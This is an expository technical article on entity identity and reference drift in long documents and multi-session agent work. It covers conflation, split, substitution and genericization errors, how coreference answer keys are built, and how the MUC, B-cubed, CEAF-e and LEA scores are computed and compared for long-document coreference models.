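# Entity identity and reference drift in long contexts and multi-session agent work

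## Entities, mentions and the four ways identity goes wrong

Entity identity means which particular person, company, file or product a piece of text refers to. A long contract may refer to one firm two hundred times, using its full name, a shortened name, "the Supplier" or "it". A reader has to work out that all these expressions refer to the same firm, and that a very similar name in the annex refers to a different one. Language models have to do the same, and so do agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as file search and email. An agent that confuses two companies can still write a fluent, well-organised paragraph about the wrong one, and a reader will not be able to spot the mistake from the wording alone.

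### Mentions and what they depend on

An *entity* is a particular person, organisation, place, object, file or record that a text or task is about. *Neural Networks for Entity Matching* (Barlaug and Gulla, 2020) defines an entity as something of unique existence, and adds that it can be abstract, such as a company or an event. A *mention* is a stretch of text, such as a name, description or pronoun, that refers to an entity. *Coreference* is the relation between mentions that refer to the same entity. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he" as three mentions of one man.

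Writers shorten their mentions of an entity after introducing it. In the textbook chapter *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a passage introduces an executive as "Victoria Chen, CFO of Megabucks Banking" and then calls her "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". Readers can follow this because they keep a mental list of the people and things a text has introduced, which linguists call a discourse model. A full introduction adds an entity to the list, and a short mention is then enough to identify it. A colleague who saw only the second half of the passage wouldn't know who "she" was. Many failures in agent work happen for the same reason, since agents constantly pass text to readers (often themselves, a session later) who never saw the introduction.

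### Three tasks on one contract file

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company that buys metal has an agent review its contracts over six sessions. The file holds papers on Halden Metals AS and on Halden Metals Trading Ltd ("AS" and "Ltd" are the Norwegian and British labels for a limited company). It also holds papers on two people called Anna Berg. One is a director of Halden Metals AS and the other is an auditor. A careful reviewer would begin with a *registry*, a list of known entities, each with a fixed identifier, aliases and distinguishing facts:

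| Identifier | Name | Aliases in the file | Distinguishing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Halden Metals AS | Halden Metals, Halden, the Supplier | Norwegian company |
| C2 | Halden Metals Trading Ltd | Halden Trading, Halden | British company |
| P1 | Anna Berg | A. Berg, Ms Berg | director of C1 |
| P2 | Anna Berg | A. Berg, Ms Berg | auditor |

Suppose the agent reads this in the first session: "Halden Metals AS will deliver 400 tonnes a year. Director Anna Berg signed for the company, and she confirmed the price."

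*Coreference resolution* groups the mentions that refer to the same entity, such as "Halden Metals AS" with "the company" and "Anna Berg" with "she". It links mentions only to each other within the passage, so the grouping can be correct even if nobody knows which Anna Berg signed.

*Entity linking* matches a mention to an entry in a list of known entities, or decides that it has no entry. Here it links "Anna Berg" to P1, based on the word "director" and the fact that she signed for C1. If the passage had mentioned a shipping firm that isn't in the registry, the right answer would be "no entry". Jurafsky and Martin separate this step from coreference. A reader can recognize that every "Washington" in an article refers to the same thing and still need to work out whether it is the state, the capital or the president.

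*Record matching* decides whether two stored records describe the same entity. The buyer's payment system might have a row for "HALDEN METALS, Oslo" while its contracts database has one for "Halden Metals AS, Oslo". The evidence is whatever the fields contain, which may include no prose. Barlaug and Gulla point out that this matching, unlike coreference resolution, does not have to consider a wider textual context. The survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020) adds that the problem arises where no reference list of entities exists yet. With such a list, one could link both rows to it instead.

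A *unique identifier* would settle the matter. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) defines this as an attribute that is the same in two records exactly when the records refer to the same entity. Company registration numbers are meant to work this way, but names don't, and cases like the two Anna Bergs are not unusual. The paper cites a count from MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, in which 15,980 publications had a "J. Lee" among their authors and more than two thirds of all authors shared a name with at least one other.

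Barlaug and Gulla list fifteen names for record matching and its close variants. "Entity resolution" is the most confusing of them, because Jurafsky and Martin use it for entity linking, while Binette and Steorts use it for record matching. A claim that a product is good at entity resolution is therefore unclear unless the reader knows what the product takes as input (running text or database rows) and what it produces (groups, links to a list, or matched pairs).

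How finely entities need to be distinguished depends on the purpose. Barlaug and Gulla note that one database may list households where another lists individuals. Similarly, a newspaper that writes "Halden" may mean the whole business, in which case neither C1 nor C2 is quite the right link. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026), a conceptual paper about agents that match records, observes that a match good enough for tidying a product catalogue may not be good enough for legal compliance. In contract review, the unit has to be the legal person, because that is who owes the money.

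### Four errors

*Conflation* is treating two entities as one, which database people call a false merge. In the third session the agent finds a late-delivery penalty in a contract with Halden Metals Trading Ltd and files it under "Halden Metals", next to the terms agreed with Halden Metals AS. Later someone asks whether the Norwegian company owes a penalty. The agent says yes, and the buyer sends a claim to Halden Metals AS, which owes nothing. Conflation is also awkward to undo, because separating the two firms' facts requires knowing where each fact came from, and the entry may not record that.

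*Split*, or a missed merge, is the reverse error of treating one entity as two or more. The agent opens one entry for "Halden Metals AS" and another for "the Supplier" in a second agreement, although both are C1. Every fact in both entries is true, but when the buyer asks how much it has committed to spend with Halden Metals AS, the answer leaves out one of the agreements, and a purchase that should have needed approval goes through without it. Requiring records to match exactly makes this error more likely. Binette and Steorts describe a law in the US state of Georgia under which a voter's registration could be put on hold because a typing error or a variant spelling kept it from matching another official record.

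Kummerfeld and Klein (2013), in *Error-Driven Analysis of Challenges in Coreference Resolution*, defined these two errors by the repairs they need. Their procedure turns a program's groups of mentions into the correct groups, step by step, and names each error after the step that fixes it. If the repair has to split a group, the program had conflated entities. In one of their examples, it had grouped a man called Rashid with "the Rashid case". If the repair has to merge groups, the program had divided an entity, as when "President Clinton" and "Mr. Clinton" were in one group and the "I" of Clinton's own quoted speech was in another. Separate categories cover mentions and entities that are missing or spurious. *Mahānāma* (2025), which concerns entities in literary text, adapts this scheme.

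*Substitution* puts one entity where another belongs, while still treating them as distinct. In the fifth session the agent has to send an amendment to the director for signature. Its notes correctly separate the two Anna Bergs, but it emails the auditor, so confidential terms reach someone with no authority to sign them. A check of the stored entries would find no error, because nothing in them is mixed or duplicated and the mistake lies in a single use. Beránek describes the typical case as a less prominent entity being replaced by a more prominent namesake, and writes the three errors in a compact notation. Conflation is {A, B} → X, where two different things get one representation. Split is A → {A₁, A₂}, and substitution is A → B.

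Repair-based counting has no separate category for substitution. Suppose a "she" that refers to the director is grouped with the auditor's mentions. Under Kummerfeld and Klein's rules, fixing this means separating the "she" from the auditor's mentions and joining it to the director's, so the error counts as one conflation and one division. This is a reasonable way to count errors in groups of mentions, but it is less helpful for working out why an email went to the wrong person.

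*Genericization* replaces a specific entity with a description that no longer identifies it. "Halden Metals Trading Ltd must give 90 days' notice" becomes "a supplier must give 90 days' notice". The new sentence is true, so the error is easy to miss, but nobody can act on it. In the next session the agent has to look the contract up again or guess which supplier it was, and a wrong guess is a substitution. English generally uses "a" to introduce something new, so a later reader of "a supplier" may well create a new entry for it, which is a split. A short mention is harmless if a reader who has only the text can tell which entity it refers to, as with "the company" one line after the full name.

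An agent can identify an entity correctly and still have a fact about it wrong. Suppose Halden Metals AS changed its name halfway through the review. An agent that kept separate entries under the old and new names would have split one firm into two. If it kept one entry but went on using a superseded address, it would have the right firm and a stale fact. Beránek makes the same distinction for renamings and acquisitions. The distinction is worth keeping in any count of errors, because updating the address fixes the stale fact but not the split.

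### Drift over distance and over steps

*Reference drift* occurs when, over a long text or several steps, a reader or program comes to take an expression as referring to a different entity, or to no definite entity. It consists of the same four errors, arising gradually. For example, "Halden" means Halden Metals AS in the first session. By the fourth, after reading a series of documents about Halden Metals Trading Ltd, the agent takes "Halden" in its own earlier note to mean that company, although no single step looks careless.

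Novák and colleagues measure the *range* of an entity, the number of words between its first and last mention. In one collection of short German texts, 95 per cent of the entities with more than one mention have a range of at most 165 words. In a collection of French novel excerpts, the 95 per cent threshold is 11,583 words. A program that reads a few pages at a time will never process the first and last mentions of an entity with that range together.

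*Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) distinguishes two errors that can occur over a series of steps. In *binding drift*, the agent picks the right entity at the first step but acts on a different one later. This can happen because the agent interprets a pronoun afresh, a namesake has become more prominent, or the original identification is no longer in context. In *error propagation*, the agent picks the wrong entity at the start and carries it forward. Suppose a task concerns the director. If the agent opens the director's file, adds a note, and then emails "her" at the auditor's address, that is binding drift. If it opens the auditor's file first and consistently acts on the auditor after that, it is error propagation. The two errors need different remedies, because a rule that holds the agent to its first identification prevents binding drift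 but also makes a wrong first identification last to the end.

When an agent has picked the wrong entity, later lookups may not reveal the mistake. If it picks Halden Metals Trading Ltd by mistake and then looks up "the company's director", it will find a real director of a real company. Beránek describes how searches can reinforce such a mistake. An agent that has decided the auditor signed the contract searches for "Anna Berg auditor", finds many results, and may treat them as confirmation, although they are evidence only that such a person exists.

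### Where a reference can live between source and output

The *source document* is usually the best place to settle identity, because it has the full legal names, the registration numbers and the signature block. But a reference in it can depend on text several pages away. If "the Supplier" appears on page 14 and is defined on page 1, an agent that loads only page 14 can't tell which firm the term refers to.

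A *context window* is the text a model can take in at once, including its instructions, the documents it has loaded and its own earlier output. Text outside the window doesn't affect what the model writes next unless some step brings it back in. Loading a document verbatim preserves its names but puts the two Haldens and the two Anna Bergs in the same window, so the model has to keep track of which facts belong to which.

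*Compaction* replaces an agent's earlier context with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that work can continue when the window is nearly full. The agent then can't see the original wording unless it reopens the source. The details lost can be as short as "AS" or "the auditor", and a summary reads perfectly well without them. Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. "Halden Metals AS, director Anna Berg" can become "Halden (Berg)" in one round and "a supplier" in the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies repeated, lossy summarising as the main driver of what it calls semantic drift, a broader term for any gradual departure of stored knowledge from the truth.

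A *memory store* holds facts outside the model's context, and the agent retrieves them in later sessions. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) explain that developers build these stores because limited context windows make it hard for an agent to stay consistent over long work. Their paper, *MemFail*, divides what a store does into three operations, and each can cause identity errors. Summarising can remove a detail that matters. In the paper's example, "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts", and "Anna Berg, the auditor" can become "Anna Berg" in the same way. Storing can merge a new fact into an existing entry, which conflates two people if they share a name. Retrieving can return something that is worded similarly but wrong for the question, such as the auditor's phone number when the question is about the director.

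A *handoff* passes work to another agent or a later session through a written message or summary. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied messages between cooperating agents and describe pronouns, variable names and record keys that are passed on without any indication of what they stand for, so that later steps attach them to different things. In one of their cases, agents working on an arithmetic puzzle wrote T and E for quantities that existed in two rounds, left off the round numbers, and ended up relating a quantity from one round to a quantity from the other. The equivalent in the Halden example is a note at the end of the fourth session that reads, "Waiting for Anna's signature, then close the Halden file." Whoever wrote it could see the whole inventory and knew which Anna and which Halden they meant, but the agent that opens the fifth session has only the note.

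The *final output* is the letter, report or payment instruction that somebody acts on, and it can hide every earlier loss. Formal documents need full names, so a model that has only "Halden" may add "Metals AS" or "Metals Trading Ltd" to complete the address line. The letter looks equally exact with either name.

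## Building an answer key and scoring it

To count conflations, splits and substitutions, an evaluator needs a record of the right answers. In coreference research this record is an *answer key*, a text in which people have marked the mentions that count and grouped those that refer to the same entity. A program then produces its own groups for the same text, known as the *response*, and a formula turns the differences between the two into a score. That score depends heavily on the choices behind the key and the formula. On one standard measure, a program that merges two companies into one can still score 0.94 out of 1.

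### Choosing entities and marking mentions

Annotators first need to know which entities count, and existing keys differ on this. OntoNotes, the most widely used English collection, draws mainly on news and conversation and covers entities of every kind. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor, 2020) describes LitBank, which takes passages of about 2,000 words from 100 works of fiction and covers only six types of entity. People account for 83.1 per cent of its 29,103 mentions, and organisations for just 149. A good score on LitBank is therefore very weak evidence that a program can tell two metal companies apart. For the Halden file, the registry already lists the entities that matter, and the annotators would add anyone else who can sign, or who can owe or receive money.

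The annotators then mark the mentions, and they need a rule for where each one begins and ends. LitBank's annotators take the longest phrase that refers to the entity, so "the boy who painted the fence and ate lunch" is one mention. In LitBank, 54.3 per cent of mentions are pronouns and 12.2 per cent are names. A score averaged over all mentions therefore mostly reflects pronouns, while confusing the two Haldens would mostly affect names and short descriptions.

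The scorer also needs a rule for matching mentions. Novák and colleagues accept a program's mention if it has the same head, the main word of the phrase, as a mention in the key. When they required the whole phrase to match, programs that mark only head words lost about 30 points out of 100. Their main score also leaves out *singletons*, entities with only one mention. That would be a poor choice for contracts, where a guarantor may appear only once, in the signature block, and still owe a large sum.

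Grouping the mentions requires more rules. The OntoNotes rules treat a phrase after "is", such as "the Supplier" in "Halden Metals AS is the Supplier", as a description of the subject, not as another mention of it. Bamman and colleagues record such phrases as a separate kind of link, and only where the sentence asserts an identity that currently holds. An answer key for contracts has to treat these sentences as linking the two names, because contracts often define their short names this way.

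Plurals are another difficulty, because "the Parties" refers to two companies at once. Most keys allow a mention to belong to only one group, and annotators often skip such plurals. *GOLEMcoref* (van Cranenburgh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a key for fan fiction in seven languages, in which annotators link each such plural to its members with an "includes" relation. The key contains 2,431 of these relations in 827,000 tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). Contracts use "the Parties" constantly, and without a similar relation the key can't show whether an agent has identified the right two firms.

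### Mergers, transformations and hidden identities

Some pairs of mentions are neither clearly the same entity nor clearly different ones, which linguists call *near-identity*. Bamman and colleagues repeat an example about Postville, a town that was once all white and all Christian and has since become diverse. The passage contrasts the town with its former self by mentioning people who prefer "the old Postville", so the annotation puts mentions of the two versions in separate groups. In *The Scarlet Pimpernel*, France has just turned from a monarchy into a republic, but the author writes of a single France that has lasted for centuries, so LitBank keeps all the mentions in one group. The grouping depends on how the writer presents the entity, which may have changed a good deal in either case.

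That test would be risky for a firm before and after a merger. Suppose Halden Metals AS absorbs a competitor and its press office starts to write about "the new Halden". The company still owes its old debts, so a contract key should follow the legal person. If Halden Metals AS survives the merger, it remains C1, and the absorbed firm keeps its own identifier with the date on which it ceased to exist. If both firms dissolve into a newly registered company, the new company gets a third identifier and dated links to its predecessors. Someone studying market share might reasonably prefer one continuous entity. Either way, the annotators need the rule in writing before they start, or two careful people will produce different keys from the same file.

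Fairy tales contain more drastic changes. Han, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *FantasyCoref*, annotated 211 stories by the Brothers Grimm and three other fantasy texts. They treat a character who changes form or status as one entity as long as the underlying identity persists, so the frog and the king's son he turns into share a group. They found such changes in about a quarter of the stories, compared with one of 100 sampled OntoNotes documents. Van Cranenburgh's annotators also found a character whose body another character inhabits, so knowing whose body it is is no longer enough to tell which character is meant. Office work has milder versions of the problem, such as a file that an agent renames, edits and exports in another format.

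Annotators also have to decide whose knowledge the groups should reflect. In *Cinderella*, the prince complains that "the stranger-maiden" has escaped, unaware that she is the daughter of the man he is talking to. Han and colleagues annotate from the viewpoint of an omniscient writer, so they treat the stranger-maiden and Cinderella as one entity from the start. They do the same with honest mistakes. When a robber in *The Bremen Town-Musicians* reports that a man with a knife stabbed him in the leg, but it was a dog that bit him, they group the "man" with the dog. Gaps in knowledge like these occur in 36.4 per cent of their stories. LitBank's annotators similarly take the viewpoint of a reader who has finished the book.

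An omniscient key works for testing whether a program has understood a finished text, but it can be unfair to an agent that has to act along the way. Suppose the Halden file mentions an unnamed "adviser" in the second session, and a letter in the sixth reveals that the adviser is Anna Berg, the auditor. An agent that kept the two apart until the letter arrived was right, and one that merged them in the second session was guessing. The omniscient key would count a split against the first agent but not the second. A key for work over several sessions should therefore record when the file first contained enough evidence for each identity.

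### Whether annotators agree

To test whether the rules are clear enough, at least two people annotate the same text independently. The evaluator then applies the usual coreference scores, with one person's groups as the key and the other's as the response. Han and colleagues avoided kappa, the standard statistic for agreement between annotators, because it penalises a mention in the wrong group too heavily. Their three annotators' agreement averaged 83.0 out of 100 in the first round and 87.0 in the third.

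Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the measure. On ten LitBank texts that two people annotated, agreement was 95.5 by the MUC measure but 87.7 by CEAF-e. It also varies between languages. In the GOLEMcoref stories, agreement ranged from 63.4 for Spanish to 90.4 for Chinese, with English at 77.6, before another person settled the disagreements. Where trained people disagree this much, a difference of a point or two between programs is hard to interpret.

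### Why long texts are costly, and the BookCoref pipeline

An annotator marking references on page 300 has to remember or look up every entity from the earlier pages. Many projects avoid this problem by shortening the text or limiting how far annotators search for links. OntoNotes divides its longer documents into parts. Novák and colleagues mention a collection of Czech speech in which each document stops after 50 sentences, and other collections whose annotators look for links only within 13 sentences. An answer key that covers only a few pages can't test whether a program tracks an entity across a book.

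Annotating whole texts is slow. The GOLEMcoref annotators each needed 76 to 151 hours for roughly 100,000 words. To prevent fatigue, they worked no more than two hours at a sitting and eight hours a week, so even the fastest needed more than two months.

*BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) combines a little manual annotation with a lot of automatic annotation. Three experts spent around 120 hours marking the characters in *Pride and Prejudice* and *Siddhartha*, 194,280 words in all. Their annotations and an existing one of *Animal Farm* form the hand-made key. At the same pace, the other 50 books, with 10.8 million tokens, would have taken well over 6,000 hours. A pipeline of programs annotated those instead, starting from a list of each book's characters taken from Wikidata or online study guides.

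*Character linking* comes first. An entity-linking program, which the researchers retrained on LitBank, finds names and descriptions such as "Miss Bingley" and matches each to an entry on the character list. It ignores pronouns.

A language model, Qwen2 7B, then *filters* the links. It reads each mention with 400 words of surrounding text and answers yes or no to whether the mention refers to the assigned character. The pipeline drops every link that gets a no. A wrong link at this stage does more harm than a missing one, because later steps build on it. In one sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, Miss Bingley sees that "her brother" is in love. The linking program assigned "her brother" to Mr Darcy, and without the filter, the next step also assigned the "him" later in the sentence to Darcy. With the filter, the wrong link was removed, and the next step correctly identified both as Charles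 Bingley.

The third step *expands* the groups. A coreference program reads the book in windows of at most 1,500 words and adds pronouns and other descriptions to the characters already found in each window. It can't do this for a character with no explicit mention in the window, so the pipeline then combines ten windows at a time and runs a second expansion. The second expansion links "his sister" in one passage to Georgiana Darcy, whom the original window never names.

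Finally, the pipeline *joins* the stretches by grouping all mentions with the same character name. Each mention already has a name from the list, so the pipeline doesn't need to compare passages directly to determine whether a "she" in chapter 2 and a "she" in chapter 50 are the same woman. However, a character missing from the list gets no group.

Martinelli and colleagues checked the pipeline against the three hand-annotated books. In the table below, precision is the percentage of the pipeline's assignments that were correct, and recall is the percentage of the characters' mentions that it found and assigned correctly.

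| After this step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Character linking | 88.6 | 30.9 |
| Language-model filter | 93.8 | 29.8 |
| Expansion in single windows | 90.3 | 80.4 |
| Expansion in groups of ten windows | 83.2 | 89.8 |

The finished annotation scored 80.5 on CoNLL F1, the usual summary score, and 74.7 without the filter. Its MUC score was 93.3, which the researchers note is close to the 96.1 their annotators reached with each other. That comparison is weaker than it looks because MUC is the most lenient of the common measures, and the human figure comes from a sample of only 2,000 words, too short to test whether people agree over long distances. Because of their errors, the automatic annotations are better suited to training a program than to evaluating one, and the researchers use them that way, keeping the hand-made key for the tests.

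Mentions of the same entity are much further apart in BookCoref than in earlier keys. The average distance between two mentions is about 480 tokens in LitBank, 34,880 in BookCoref's hand-annotated books and 73,432 in its automatically annotated set. These averages cover every pair of mentions, so they depend largely on the length of the text. If a character appears evenly throughout a book, two random mentions will be a third of the book apart on average, which is about 72,000 tokens for the average book in the automatic set. Most pronouns in these books are still within a few lines of the name they stand for.

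### Five scores

The formulas below follow Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?* Here k is a group of mentions in the key, r is a group in the response, |k| is the number of mentions in k, and |k ∩ r| is the number that k and r share. Each measure has a recall (how much of the key the program recovered) and a precision (how much of the response is right). F1 combines them:

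F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For MUC, B-cubed and LEA, the formula for recall is enough, because swapping the key and the response turns it into precision.

*MUC* counts links. Holding a group of eight mentions together takes at least seven links. If the response scatters those eight mentions over three groups, two of the links are missing. With p(k) for the number of pieces into which the response divides k,

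MUC recall = Σ (|k| − p(k)) / Σ (|k| − 1), summing over all k.

*B-cubed* works mention by mention. For each mention, it takes the share of that mention's key group that the program has put in the same group, and averages over all mentions:

B-cubed recall = Σ (|k ∩ r|² / |k|) / Σ |k|, where the upper sum runs over all pairs of k and r.

*CEAF-e* compares whole entities. It defines the similarity of two groups as

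φ(k, r) = 2 × |k ∩ r| / (|k| + |r|)

and pairs each key group with at most one response group so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Recall is this total divided by the number of key groups, and precision is the total divided by the number of response groups.

*CoNLL F1* is the plain average of the F1 values of MUC, B-cubed and CEAF-e.

*LEA*, which Moosavi and Strube proposed as a replacement, counts every possible link within a group. A group of n mentions has n(n − 1)/2 of them, written links(n) here. LEA takes the share of links that the program got right in each group and weights it by the group's size:

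LEA recall = Σ [ |k| × Σ links(|k ∩ r|) / links(|k|) ] / Σ |k|

The inner sum runs over the response groups. A singleton has no pairs, so LEA gives it one link to itself.

### One merge and one split

Suppose the Halden file mentions Halden Metals AS eight times and Halden Metals Trading Ltd twice, and an agent puts all ten mentions in one group. The response then has no separate group for the British company.

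For MUC, the key needs 7 + 1 = 8 links and the response contains them all, so recall is 1. The response uses nine links to connect its ten mentions and one of them is wrong, so precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and F1 is 0.94.

B-cubed recall is also 1, because every mention is grouped with all the other mentions of the same entity. A mention's precision is the share of its group that refers to the same entity as it does, which is 0.8 for eight of the mentions and 0.2 for the other two. The average precision is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68, and F1 is 0.81.

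CEAF-e can pair the merged group with only one company. The group's similarity is 16/18 = 0.89 to Halden Metals AS and 4/12 = 0.33 to Halden Metals Trading Ltd, so CEAF-e pairs it with the Norwegian company and leaves the British one unmatched. Recall is 0.89 / 2 = 0.44, precision is 0.89 / 1 = 0.89, and F1 is 0.59. The average of the three measures, CoNLL F1, is 0.78.

LEA scores the links between mentions. Ten mentions have 45 possible links, of which 28 correctly join mentions of Halden Metals AS and one correctly joins the two mentions of Halden Metals Trading Ltd. Precision is therefore 29/45 = 0.64, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.78.

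In the matching split, all ten mentions refer to Halden Metals AS, but the agent puts the eight uses of its name in one group and the two uses of "the Supplier" in another. This swaps the key and the response, so precision and recall also swap and every F1 stays the same.

| Measure | Merge: recall | Merge: precision | Split: recall | Split: precision | F1 in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
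| B-cubed | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| CEAF-e | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| CoNLL F1 | | | | | 0.78 |
| LEA | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

To see which error a program tends to make, an evaluator has to look at precision and recall separately and interpret them the opposite way for CEAF-e. A merge lowers precision on MUC, B-cubed and LEA, but on CEAF-e it mainly lowers recall, because an entity in the key is left unmatched.

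Losing a company barely lowers the MUC score because MUC counts one wrong link, whatever that link joins. If each company had five mentions, most people would judge the merge to be worse. B-cubed would fall to 0.67 and LEA to 0.62, but MUC would stay at 0.94. In an extreme case from Moosavi and Strube, putting every mention from a standard test set of 222 documents into a single group gives a MUC score of 87.9 out of 100, while the best program they examined scored about 73.

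B-cubed and CEAF-e, the other two parts of the average, also have faults. When Moosavi and Strube added 1,350 wrong pairs of mentions to a program's output, MUC fell, but the other two scores rose, and the average of the three fell only from 63.4 to 63.3. B-cubed and CEAF-e give some credit for any mention that appears in both the key and the response, even if all its links are wrong. CEAF-e also ignores correct links in groups that it leaves unpaired. A program that finds all eight mentions of an entity but divides them into two groups of four scores 0.44 on that entity, while a program that finds only four of them scores 0.67.

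Long texts make the disagreement worse. On the hand-annotated books, Martinelli and colleagues scored one widely used program's output at 83.1 by MUC and 2.4 by CEAF-e. The gap is probably partly because the key has only about 22 characters per book, so a program that produces hundreds of small groups has its CEAF-e total divided by hundreds. When they scored the same output in separate stretches of 1,500 tokens, CEAF-e rose to 23.4. But scoring in stretches doesn't test whether the program grouped a character's mentions together from one chapter to the next.

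### Cost, vague descriptions and range

The merge and the split in the Halden example have equal F1 values but quite different consequences. The merge could lead the buyer to claim a penalty from the wrong company, while the split could leave an agreement out of a total. Both errors also affect the score less when the rest of the file is grouped correctly. If the file contained twenty more entities with ten mentions each, all grouped correctly, CoNLL F1 would be 0.99 despite the merge.

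LEA can partly fix this because its weights don't have to be group sizes. Moosavi and Strube suggest choosing them to suit the task. In the larger file, giving the merged Halden group a weight of 100 instead of 10 would lower LEA from 0.99 to 0.94. Someone still has to decide how much weight each entity gets, and LEA would score a merge and its matching split the same under the new weights. A list of the entities an agent merged or split, with the likely consequence of each error, is more useful than any of these averages for deciding whether to deploy it.

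None of the five scores detects genericization, because they only compare two groupings of the mentions in one fixed text. If an agent's summary refers to "a supplier" throughout, a program can group every mention correctly and score 1, even though no reader can tell which supplier is meant. To find the loss, an evaluator has to check the source to see which registry entry each description stands for.

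The formulas also leave out range, the distance between an entity's first and last mentions. A link between neighbouring sentences counts as much as one across fifty pages, and there are many more short links. In LitBank, half the entities span 173 tokens or fewer, and for 95 per cent of pronouns, the nearest earlier mention of the same entity is among the previous nine mentions. A program can do well on short links and still fail to link a company's mention on the first page to its mention in the annex.

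Novák and colleagues tried and failed to design a score for long-range entities alone, because the range of a program's group depends on the program's own mistakes. Suppose the score covers only entities with a range of at least 1,500 words, and Halden Metals Trading Ltd has a range of 1,520 in the key. A program finds all the company's mentions except the last, so its group has a range of only 1,480. That is below the threshold, so the scorer treats the company as completely missing because of one missed mention. The organisers judged this unfairly harsh. A false merge can also stretch a short-range entity past the threshold.

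They instead sorted whole documents by the range of their entities and looked at how the ordinary score changed as the range grew. They call this an approximation, because a document with long-range entities also contains many short-range ones, and documents differ in language, genre and annotation rules.

An evaluator could also apply the threshold to the key alone, selecting mentions by the range of their key entity. Bamman and colleagues did something similar when they computed B-cubed only over mentions whose key entity was not a singleton. With this method, a program that missed the last mention of Halden Metals Trading Ltd would lose only a little of its score. The score would still not reflect a false merge of several short-range entities, because none of their mentions would be selected.

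## Grouping mentions automatically in long documents

A coreference program that works well on a few pages may work badly on a book. The best program that Martinelli and colleagues tested scored 82.2 on CoNLL F1 on separate passages of about 1,500 tokens, but none scored above 67.0 on the whole novels those passages came from. The main kinds of program differ in how much text they can access when they link two mentions, and in what information they keep from text they can no longer access.

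### Models that score antecedents

Many coreference programs use an *encoder*, a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. Such a program finds the mentions and then looks for each one's *antecedent*, an earlier mention of the same entity. It scores the candidates and links the mention to the highest-scoring one, or starts a new group if none scores well enough.

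Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, built a program of this kind for characters in French novels. It compares two mentions using the encoder's numbers and clues such as gender and distance, then gives the pair a score between 0 and 1. It links them only if the score is at least 0.5. Each novel has about 13,000 mentions, which make some 87 million possible pairs, so the program considers only the previous 30 mentions for a pronoun and the previous 300 for a name or description. The limit of 30 suits pronouns, since 95 per cent of them come within seven mentions of their antecedent. Names and descriptions are harder, because 1 per cent of them come more than 1,700 mentions after their antecedent.

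Given the correct mentions, the program ranked a correct antecedent first for 88 per cent of them. For 2 per cent, no correct antecedent was available to it, and for the other 10 per cent, one was available but the program chose wrongly.

The program reconnects distant names by extending its local decisions to the whole novel. If it has linked "Sir Ralph Brown" to "Raphael" wherever the two appear close together, it links them everywhere. A phrase like "Ralph and Mr. Delmare" suggests two people, so the program also avoids merging those names later. In documents of more than 20,000 tokens, these rules raised the B-cubed score by 5 to 10 points. They would be risky in the Halden file, where the director and the auditor have the same name. One wrong link between two nearby uses of "Anna Berg" could spread through all six sessions.

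This program needs little computing power and was trained on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Larger encoders are harder to use on books, because the computation needed to read a text in one piece grows with the square of its length. Martinelli and colleagues estimate that training one such program, Maverick, on a single book of 300,000 tokens would take more than 1,200 GB of memory. They adapted it to find mentions in windows of 4,000 tokens and then group the mentions from the whole book. This version processed their three hand-annotated books, 229,000 tokens in all, in about three minutes on one consumer graphics card.

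### Models that keep a list of entities

An *incremental* program reads the text in order and stores a numerical summary of each entity it has found. It compares each new mention with these summaries instead of with thousands of earlier mentions. One such program, Longdoc, processed the same three books in 26 seconds and used less than half as much memory as Maverick.

The stored list is often called a *cache*, and it may have a size limit. Longdoc has a setting that drops the least recently used entity, although Martinelli and colleagues let it keep every entity in their tests. Another program, Dual cache, keeps 25 recently used entities in one list and 25 frequently used ones in another. The second list protects a main character who is absent for several chapters, but not a minor character. A guarantor who appears on page 1 of a contract and again in the annex is neither recent nor frequent,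 so the program could easily drop it and later create a second entity for the same firm. Dual cache was also slower, taking nearly eight minutes to process the three books.

### Models that write tags into the text

A generative language model can group mentions by copying out the document and adding a numbered tag to each one. "Halden Metals AS" and "the company" might both get the number 1, and "Anna Berg" the number 2. Some teams *fine-tune* a model, training it further on annotated texts, while others only *prompt* it with instructions and a few worked examples.

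Both methods require the model to copy out the text, which takes a lot of computation for a book. Martinelli and colleagues estimate that a model would need a context window of more than 300,000 tokens to read their longest hand-annotated book and write it out again. Splitting the book into short pieces avoids the need for such a large window but takes many requests. One fine-tuned system processes six sentences per request, so it would need roughly 670 requests for a 100,000-word novel whose sentences average 25 words.

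Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025) organise a yearly competition in which teams run their programs on the same texts. In *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, they give the cost of prompting for one team, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported spending about $235. The test collection had at most 550,000 words. If the team spent the whole sum on the test run, a 100,000-word novel would cost at least $43 at the same rate.

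A model may also change the text while copying it, which makes it hard to tell where its tags belong. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, found that one published method had excluded such outputs from its score. Including those outputs lowered the score from about 89 to 59, even though the model had been given the correct mentions and only had to number them. To prevent these changes, they ask the model for one number at a time and have ordinary software insert it into the text. The model then can't alter the wording, but it has to answer once for every mention, or about 7,800 times for an average book in Martinelli and colleagues' hand-annotated set.

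### The 2026 results

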